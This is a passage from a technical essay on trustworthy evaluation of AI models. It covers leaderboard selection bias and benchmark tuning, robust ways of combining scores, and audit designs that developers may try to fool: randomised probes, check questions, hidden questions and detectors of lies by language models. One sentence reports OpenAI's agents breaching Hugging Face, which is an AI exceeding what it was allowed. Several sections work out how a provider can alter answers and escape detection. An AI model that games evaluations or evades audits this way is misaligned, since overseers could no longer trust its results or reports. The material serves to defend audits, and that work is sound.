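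LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points under the formula above, as does Messing's projection of a 10-point gain from 27 versions with about 3,500 votes each. For models with a median of only 163 comparisons, Messing estimated a gain of 45 points. Luck alone therefore seems to add about 10 points to a well-established score and several times as much to an early one. The simulation by Singh and colleagues appears to include real differences in quality between versions, and that part of the gain would persist in a fresh test.

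New votes won't remove gains from tuning a model to the kind of questions Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% against a fixed opponent. Its score on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and does not represent the live site. The experiment still shows that training on data similar to a benchmark's can double a model's win rate on that benchmark without improving its general knowledge.

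According to The Decoder, the operators defend such gains by arguing that it is good for models to suit the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair defence of a score that measures preference, but it doesn't help someone who uses the score to judge ability.

### What the leaderboard has changed since

After the Llama 4 release, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly available version and promised to revise their policies. For models listed shortly before their full release, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

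In its reply to the study, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025. Any model that the site tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" tag until it receives enough new votes, though the rule does not specify a number. If Arena counts old and new votes together, a model with 2,000 of each still has half of its original selection bias when Arena removes the tag.

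Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, contains neither rule. Developers may still privately test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and withdraw them. Arena does now keep a public list of retired models, which the researchers had also requested, and shows the range of ranks consistent with each model's interval. That range accounts for noise in the votes but not for the number of versions a developer tried.

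### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

An outside evaluator rarely knows how many versions a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. Their simplest calculation divides 5% by the chance that noise alone would produce a lead at least that large. The top model on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors, which noise would produce about 0.45% of the time, so its lead remains convincing with up to 11 hidden versions.

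Closely related versions give a developer fewer separate chances at a lucky score. If the hidden versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.56, the same lead would survive even if the developer had picked the best of 17 versions. With 27 versions, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the lead would survive only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after Yang and Chen allow for errors in their other estimates. Nobody outside the company can measure that correlation. Even for a family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, their estimate of it was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects.

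For most leaderboard gaps, it doesn't matter whether the developer had hidden versions, because the lead is too small to be statistically convincing even if there were none. This was true of 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers.

### Tuning for the benchmark that counts most

In the earlier example of published weights, 0.8 and 0.2, the developer had time to tune for only one benchmark and chose the one that counted more. Suppose that it can now divide its time, and that tuning for $h$ hours raises a benchmark score by $0.5\sqrt{h}$ points, so that each extra hour helps less than the one before. The best division of time is then in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 16 to 1. Out of 170 hours, the developer spends 160 on the first benchmark and 10 on the second. The combined score rises by

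$$0.5\sqrt{170\,(0.8^2+0.2^2)} \approx 5.4$$

points, although the model's general ability has not changed. With equal weights the developer would divide its time evenly and gain 4.6 points. In this example, concentrating the weights makes tuning both more profitable and more focused on one test. Inverse-variance weights can have this effect because they favour the most precise benchmark, which is often a large public one that developers know well.

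Changing the weights after each round or keeping them secret would make tuning harder. But with two benchmarks, a developer who knows its score on each can work out the weights from a single combined score, provided the two scores differ. Secret weights also prevent outsiders from checking the result. Spreading the weight over more benchmarks avoids these problems, but only if the developer can't improve all the scores with the same tuning.

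### Averages that limit one manipulated result

Suppose an evaluator has five estimates of the same ability on the same scale: 60, 61, 62, 63 and 90. The developer has manipulated the last one. It holds half the weight because its standard error is 2 points, compared with 4 for each of the others. The weighted mean is

$$0.125\,(60+61+62+63) + 0.5 \times 90 \approx 75.8$$

which is almost 13 points above the highest of the four honest results. The evaluator could instead cap the weight of any one result, for example at 25%, and share the rest among the others. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest results and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle one. The table compares these rules and gives the precision each would have if all five results were honest and independent.

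| Rule | Estimate | Estimate if the developer raises 90 to 99 | Standard error if all results are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 75.8 | 80.3 | 1.41 |
| Weights capped at 25% | 68.6 | 70.9 | 1.58 |
| Plain mean | 67.2 | 69.0 | 1.65 |
| Trimmed mean | 62 | 62 | 1.68 |
| Median | 62 | 62 | 1.84 |

A cap reduces the damage but doesn't limit it to a fixed amount, since every extra point on the manipulated result still adds a quarter of a point. The median stays between 61 and 62 whatever the fifth result is, but only because it doesn't use the original weights. A weighted median is the point with half the weight on either side, and here any value from 63 to 90 would qualify.

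The median is less precise than the weighted mean. If none of the five results was selected or tuned, the median's variance is 1.7 times that of the weighted mean, so the evaluator would need about 70% more data to reach the same standard error. The trimmed mean loses less precision but tolerates fewer bad results. If the five results were 60, 61, 62, 90 and 90, the median would still be 62, but the trimmed mean would rise to 71.

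No such rule helps when most of the results are corrupt. For example, the median of 60, 61, 90, 90 and 90 is 90. These rules also fail if all five tests draw on one leaked set of tasks that adds 10 points to each score, because every average then rises by 10. Five results that the developer supplied may also share a source of bias, so capping their combined weight makes more sense than capping each one separately.

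These rules also don't distinguish a manipulated result from an unusual but correct one. If the 90 came from the only test that gave the model enough time to plan a cyberattack, using the median would discard the most important finding. An evaluator should therefore investigate an outlying result before using a rule that ignores it.

### Adding an allowance for suspected bias

An evaluator can also correct a suspect score, as in the earlier example of leaked public tasks. She subtracts the bias she expects and adds her uncertainty about that bias to the sampling error. Suppose the developer's 93% has a standard error of 2 points. She suspects that the developer chose the best of about ten versions on the same items, which would add roughly 2 points, and that tuning added another 3. So she sets the allowance for bias at 5 points, with an uncertainty of 3. She then writes 100 new items of the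 same kind, and the version due for deployment passes 86 of them, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The table shows the two scores combined, weighted by precision, under different assumptions.

| Allowance for the developer's score | Uncertainty about the allowance | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.3% |
| 0 | 3 | 89.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 87.0% |

If deployment requires 90%, the model passes only when she takes the developer's score at face value. It fails even if she only allows for uncertainty about the bias. She can't determine which row is right from the reported 93%, because the developer could have got that score by testing one version honestly or by testing many and reporting a lucky result. A contamination check would not settle the question either, since a few hundred items may be too few to detect a leak that matters.

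The size of the allowance for possible selection or tuning is a judgement, and two careful evaluators could reasonably choose different figures. An evaluator should publish the original score, the allowance and her reasons for it, along with the estimates that other plausible allowances would give. Ideally she would set the allowance before she sees the score, so that she can't choose one that produces the verdict she wants. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the allowance would normally raise the score rather than lower it, because the developer benefits from a low result.

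Applying the same deduction to every developer would be unfair to those who tested only one version. It could also encourage them to test more, since their scores would be reduced anyway. The evaluator can avoid this by making the deduction smaller for developers who show that they tested few versions. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer fixed the set before seeing any benchmark results. They warn that a declared number alone does not prove that the set was fixed in advance. Developers can provide better evidence by letting the evaluator run the final version on new items. The evaluator can then rely on the new score without estimating how many versions came before.

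## Selecting probes when the audited party may manipulate its answers

If an auditor always runs the probe with the highest expected information gain, anyone with the same hypotheses and predictions can work out which probe comes next and prepare for it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case reported by Reuters. Japanese regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords they used, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. This let it avoid a crackdown without paying to vet its advertisers systematically.

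### Randomising the choice

In a hypothetical case, a faulty model shows its fault 90% of the time on a probe from area A and 50% of the time on a probe from area B, while a sound model never shows it. The developer can hide the fault in one area but not both, and the evaluator can run only one probe. The probe from area A is more informative, so a developer who expects the evaluator to use it will hide the fault there, and the evaluator will find nothing.

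Suppose instead that she tests area A with probability $p$ and area B otherwise. She finds the fault with probability $0.5(1-p)$ if the developer hides it in A and $0.9p$ if the developer hides it in B. The developer will pick whichever is lower, so she does best by making them equal:

$$p = \frac{0.5}{0.9+0.5} \approx 0.36$$

| Her rule | Finds the fault if hidden in A | Finds it if hidden in B | Finds it if not hidden |
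|---|---|---|---|
| Always test A | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Always test B | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Test each half the time | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Test A 36% of the time, B 64% | 32% | 32% | 64% |

The last rule finds the fault about 32% of the time, whatever the developer does. It tests A, the less informative area, more often because otherwise the developer could hide the fault there with less risk of detection. No other rule guarantees a higher detection rate, because if the developer hides the fault in A 64% of the time, any rule finds it at most about 32% of the time.

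If the developer is hiding nothing, randomising lowers the auditor's chance of finding the fault from 90% to 64%. Suppose she believes that the developer is either hiding the fault in A or hiding nothing. If she thinks the chance that it is hiding the fault is below 44%, always testing A would find more faults on average. But if the developer learned that she had reasoned this way, it would hide the fault in A.

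A third area where the fault shows half the time would raise her guarantee to 39%. An area where it shows only 10% of the time wouldn't help, because an extra area is useful only if its detection rate is above the 32% she can already guarantee.

If the auditor has more than one run, she should draw the area to test again before each one. If the runs are independent, five of them find the fault at least 86% of the time, even if the developer can change which area it protects between runs. If she instead draws one area with the same odds and uses all five runs there, the guaranteed detection rate is only 36%.

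### Answers that a company must stand by

An auditor can also use a company's earlier answers to limit what it can do later. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study a regulator who wants to know the demographic parity gap of a yes-or-no classifier, such as a lender's model for approving loans. For that model, the gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The company answers truthfully during the audit but may replace the model afterwards. The replacement has to give the same answers to the questions the regulator asked, because she could ask them again.

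The regulator also knows what type of model the company uses. The models of that type that agree with every answer so far form the version space $V$. If $\mu(h)$ is the gap that model $h$ would produce, the diameter of the version space is

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu(V) = \max_{h,h'\in V}\big[\mu(h)-\mu(h')\big]$$

When the diameter is at most $2\varepsilon$, the midpoint between the largest and smallest possible gaps is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap. It is also within $\varepsilon$ of the gap of any replacement model that gives the same answers to the earlier probes. Yan and Zhang call such an estimate manipulation-proof.

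In a simpler invented example, a regulator estimates one approval rate instead of a gap. A lender ranks 1,000 applicants by score and approves everyone above some cutoff. If it refuses the applicant in the middle, it approves at most half of them, so the regulator next asks about the applicant three quarters of the way up the ranking. Each answer halves the range of possible rates. After four answers, the range is about 6 percentage points wide, and its midpoint is within about 3 points of the true rate. The lender can later move its cutoff only within that range.

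An estimate from random sampling can be accurate at first but become inaccurate when the company changes its decisions. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the company's models can produce any pattern of decisions on one group, and the regulator samples half of that group. The company can then change its decisions on the other half, which moves the gap between groups by up to 50 percentage points.

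Their optimal rule chooses each question to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. They prove that no other deterministic rule needs fewer questions in the worst case. Computing this rule is intractable, so they also offer a more practical randomised rule that needs somewhat more questions. The company gains nothing from predicting the questions in this setting, because the guarantee covers every model consistent with its answers.

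### When any pattern of answers is possible

Four questions were enough in the lending example because each answer settled many others. If the lender's model could approve any combination of applicants, four answers would settle four applicants and leave 996 open. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that in this case

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu(V) = 2-(s_1+s_0)$$

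where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has tested. The diameter starts at 2 because the gap can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Testing 10% of each group lowers it only to 1.8, and lowering it to 0.1 would take 95% of each group. The formula depends on how many people the auditor asks about, but not on which ones, so no adaptive rule can beat a random sample with the same shares.

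Few real models can produce every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers on the audited cases and still predict well on the rest, and they conclude that adaptive selection can't help for these models either. That conclusion is less secure because they derive only a lower limit on the diameter, which doesn't show that a cleverly chosen audit would do no better than a random one.

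They compare the two directly only for a toy model, a table that stores the approvals for some applicants and refuses everyone else. With 1,000 applicants and 100 questions, the best possible choice of questions beat a random one only when the table could hold at most 70% of the applicants.

They also ran random audits of four kinds of real model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, with 500 settings and three datasets about people. Each audit covered 10% of the data. The remaining diameter grew with the model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary answers, and came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets. The settings that predicted best usually had a low diameter, so a company that only wanted accurate predictions would usually be easy to audit. But in most cases a company could switch to the setting that was hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy.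 These tests show that high-capacity models are hard to audit at random, but they don't show that adaptive selection would fail on them, because they didn't include adaptive audits.

Adaptive testing of language models relies on a similar link between questions, since it uses fitted curves to predict results on items the model hasn't attempted. An auditor can't rely on those predictions if the developer can change the model's answers to some items without affecting the others.

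### Comparing answers with what the auditor already knows

Yan and Zhang assume that the company answers the auditor truthfully, but a company might give the auditor different answers from the ones its users get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect cases for which she knows the right answers. She then checks whether the company's answers look fair and whether they are about as accurate as an honest model's would be.

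Suppose an honest model gets 15% of 1,000 labelled cases wrong, and the auditor flags any company with more than 18% wrong. A company has to change 60 answers to appear fair. If all 60 were right before, its error rate rises to 21% and the auditor flags it. But a company that knew the labels could change 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which would leave its error rate at 15%. The auditor therefore has to keep the labelled cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that if the company knows which models the auditor finds plausible, it can always find one that looks both fair and honest.

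Keeping the cases secret often wasn't enough. The researchers tested the defence on census data and photographs of celebrities and found that a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When they increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the difference a company could hide without being flagged fell to zero in only one of four settings, where the task was to say whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Honest models are all good at that task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, honest models also make many mistakes, so altered answers are difficult to tell from ordinary errors.

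An honest company could also exceed the auditor's limit and be wrongly flagged. In these tests, the limit was the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers had trained, and an honest company's model could be less accurate. The researchers' theory rules out such false alarms by assuming that every honest model counts as plausible.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider a company that alters its answers when the auditor's running estimate of unfairness looks bad. (Their "bias probes" are learned comparisons between groups, not test inputs.) They report that their adaptive method can still estimate unfairness if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false, but it needs extra questions, and how many depends on how often the company lies. An auditor would have to know that this condition holds, and a company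 that gives false answers to most of the important questions would violate it.

### Check questions and hidden questions

A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum by multiplying the unfairness the company has to hide by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, the company must change two answers to hide 1 percentage point of unfairness, and 20 to hide 10 points. If the smaller group has only 40 people, hiding 10 points takes four changed answers.

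The auditor can mix in check questions whose true answers she has obtained another way, for example by using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. She detects manipulation if the company changes at least one of them. The probability is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of questions in the audit |
| $m$ | Number of answers that the company changes |
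| $k$ | Number of check questions |
| $q$ | Chance that the company fails to recognise a check question |

If the company changes 20 of 400 answers and fails to recognise 80% of check questions, each check has a $0.8 \times 20/400 = 4\%$ chance of exposing the manipulation. Five checks detect it 18% of the time, and 50 checks detect it 87% of the time. If the company changes only two answers, 50 checks detect the manipulation 18% of the time.

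The chance of detection depends heavily on $q$, which the paper assumes to be 0.8 in its examples. If the company recognised nine in ten check questions, 50 checks would detect 20 changed answers only 22% of the time. Check questions therefore have to look like the rest of the audit, just as tests have to look like real use when a model can recognise tests.

The paper's main proposal is to hide from the company which answers the auditor checks. The company first answers a much larger set of $N$ questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then looks up a random subset of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that stops the company from seeing which answers she reads. Each lookup takes about a tenth of a second in a one-gigabyte database. The company can no longer change only the answers she checks, so it has to spread its changes over the whole set.

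It also has to allow for an unlucky draw. The paper shows that the company can pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it changes

$$\left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

answers, where $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap that passes, and $n_{\min}$ and $N_{\min}$ the sizes of the smaller group in the subset and in the full set. Suppose that the auditor draws 400 questions from 2,000, with equal groups in both, and the company must hide 10 points and wants a 95% chance of passing. The formula gives 310 changes, or 15.5% of all the answers, compared with 5% when the company knew the questions. Five checks would then detect the manipulation 48% of the time instead of 18%.

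The increase comes entirely from the square root, which is the company's safety margin. Without it, the company would change 100 of the 2,000 answers, again 5%, and five checks would be no more likely to detect the changes than before. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could therefore avoid most of the extra risk of detection. The number of changes given by the formula is also only a sufficient number, and a cleverer company might pass with fewer.

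The same reservation applies to the paper's results on real data. In one case, a model predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and its provider wants to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups. When the provider knows the questions, it changes 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 checks detect this 68% of the time. When the questions are hidden, it changes 156 of 2,778 answers, and detection rises to 90%. But the 90% figure assumes that the provider erases the whole gap, as in all seven cases the paper reports. If it erased only half, it would change 78 answers, and detection would stay at 68%. All these percentages are calculated from the formula rather than measured in attempts to catch real companies.

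Since the company knows the full set of questions, it could also make its model fair only on those questions. The full set therefore has to represent real use.

### How much access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well an auditor can detect manipulation without knowing any true answers. In their test, a dishonest developer receives one question but reports the model's response to another. The researchers chose the most similar substitute question that the model answered the opposite way with about the same confidence. They trained detectors to spot the switch in 1,500 small classifiers and varied how much of each classifier's internal workings the detector could see.

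With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the detectors did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of their size or the number of questions. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This early layer probably helps because it still carries details of the question that later layers have lost.

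They repeated the exercise for two other audits, one estimating a classifier's fairness gap and one detecting lies told by four language models. The table gives reductions in the average error of the estimated gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the fairness audit and gains in AUROC for the other two.

| Audit | More questions or transcripts | More access | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 0.04 to 0.10 with large detectors | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
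| Switched answers | Helps up to about 100 questions | About 0.19 in all | Rarely helps |
| Lies by language models | 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | 0.13 from the first layer | At most 0.035 |

An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data, depending on what she is looking for. A fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, so the answers contain nearly all the information she needs to measure it. For lies, 3,000 transcripts without internal layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one layer. For switched answers, no amount of data could replace access. Check questions can expose a false answer without any internal access because they give the auditor a true answer to compare it with, which the detectors lacked.

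The results for switched answers may overstate the value of internal access, because the developer in the test passed on the genuine internal values for the substitute question. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking several layers would be harder than faking an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried. Their plots also show the best of 64 runs at each level of resources, scored on the test data, which makes performance look somewhat better than a single run would.

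Access also helped less with kinds of lies the detectors had not been trained on. Detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others. On one kind, in which a model picks a different answer under pressure, access to more internal layers made detection worse. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception should expect much less from access than the 0.99 average suggests.

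### From small classifiers to language models

Apart from the lie-detection results, all the evidence in this section concerns yes-or-no classifiers, and most of it concerns demographic parity. A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so one changed answer proves that something is different. But language models' answers often vary, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found when they repeated safety questions.

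Even at the 2.8% disagreement rate measured on Do-Not-Answer, an honest model would produce at least one mismatch on 50 check questions 76% of the time, so the auditor would have to wait for more mismatches before raising an alarm. If she waits for five, an honest model triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time. But if a developer changes 10% of its answers and fails to recognise 80% of the checks, she detects the manipulation 62% of the time. With a classifier that never varied, she could raise the alarm after one mismatch and would detect the manipulation 98% of the time.

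The version space is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list the models consistent with its answers and there is no fixed population of inputs like the lender's applicants. Godinot and colleagues' theorem suggests that the problem is worse for models that can fit almost anything, although a developer can't necessarily change a language model's behaviour on one question without affecting others. Hidden questions would suit a bank of single prompts better than an agent's work on a server, because the company has to prepare every answer before the auditor chooses. The case for randomising is the easiest to apply to language models, since it needs only the chance that each probe finds the fault and some limit on what the developer can hide.

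### Choosing a defence

An auditor of a language model has four practical ways to make her probes harder to prepare for. Each makes her results harder to reproduce or to compare with other results.

| Defence | Effect on comparisons between models | Effect on reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Small, if every model gets the same items and none leak | Outsiders can't check the items until she publishes them |
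| Random draws from a large pool | Models answer different items, so differences are noisier | Small, if she publishes the draw afterwards |
| Fresh variants of known items | Some sets may be harder than others | Others can rerun the old variants, but a developer may have prepared for them |
| Deeper access | Developers may allow different kinds of access | Few outsiders can repeat the work |

Secret items are the best of these for comparing models, but a developer who runs the model on its own servers can record the questions during any test. The auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items before the test and the items themselves once she retires them. Outsiders can then confirm that she didn't change them after seeing the results.

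With random draws, two models no longer answer the same items, so the auditor loses the extra precision of a paired comparison. The pool also has to be too large for a developer to prepare for. If a developer has prepared for 300 of 1,000 items, a random draw of 100 will contain about 30 of the prepared items.

Fresh variants protect against memorised answers but can differ in difficulty. Suppose the average difficulty of a set of variants has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the auditor tests two models on different sets, this adds an error of 4.2 points to the difference between their scores, and using more items per set won't reduce it unless that also makes the sets more alike. She can avoid this error by giving both models the same new set, but only if she tests them at about the same time. She can also combine 50 familiar items with 50 variants and check whether the pass rate is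 lower on the variants. Near a 50% pass rate, the drop would have to be about 20 points to be distinguishable from chance, so this method detects only heavy preparation.

Deeper access depends on the developer's consent. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

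The evaluator with servers to protect may not get even that much access, but she can use check questions if the developer also sells the model to the public. She could ask the model 25 questions with short, stable answers through both her audit access and an ordinary customer account, using 50 of her 200 runs. If the developer had changed 10% of the audit answers and failed to recognise 80% of the checks, she would find at least one mismatch 88% of the time. She should first ask some of the questions twice through the customer account to learn how often honest answers differ.
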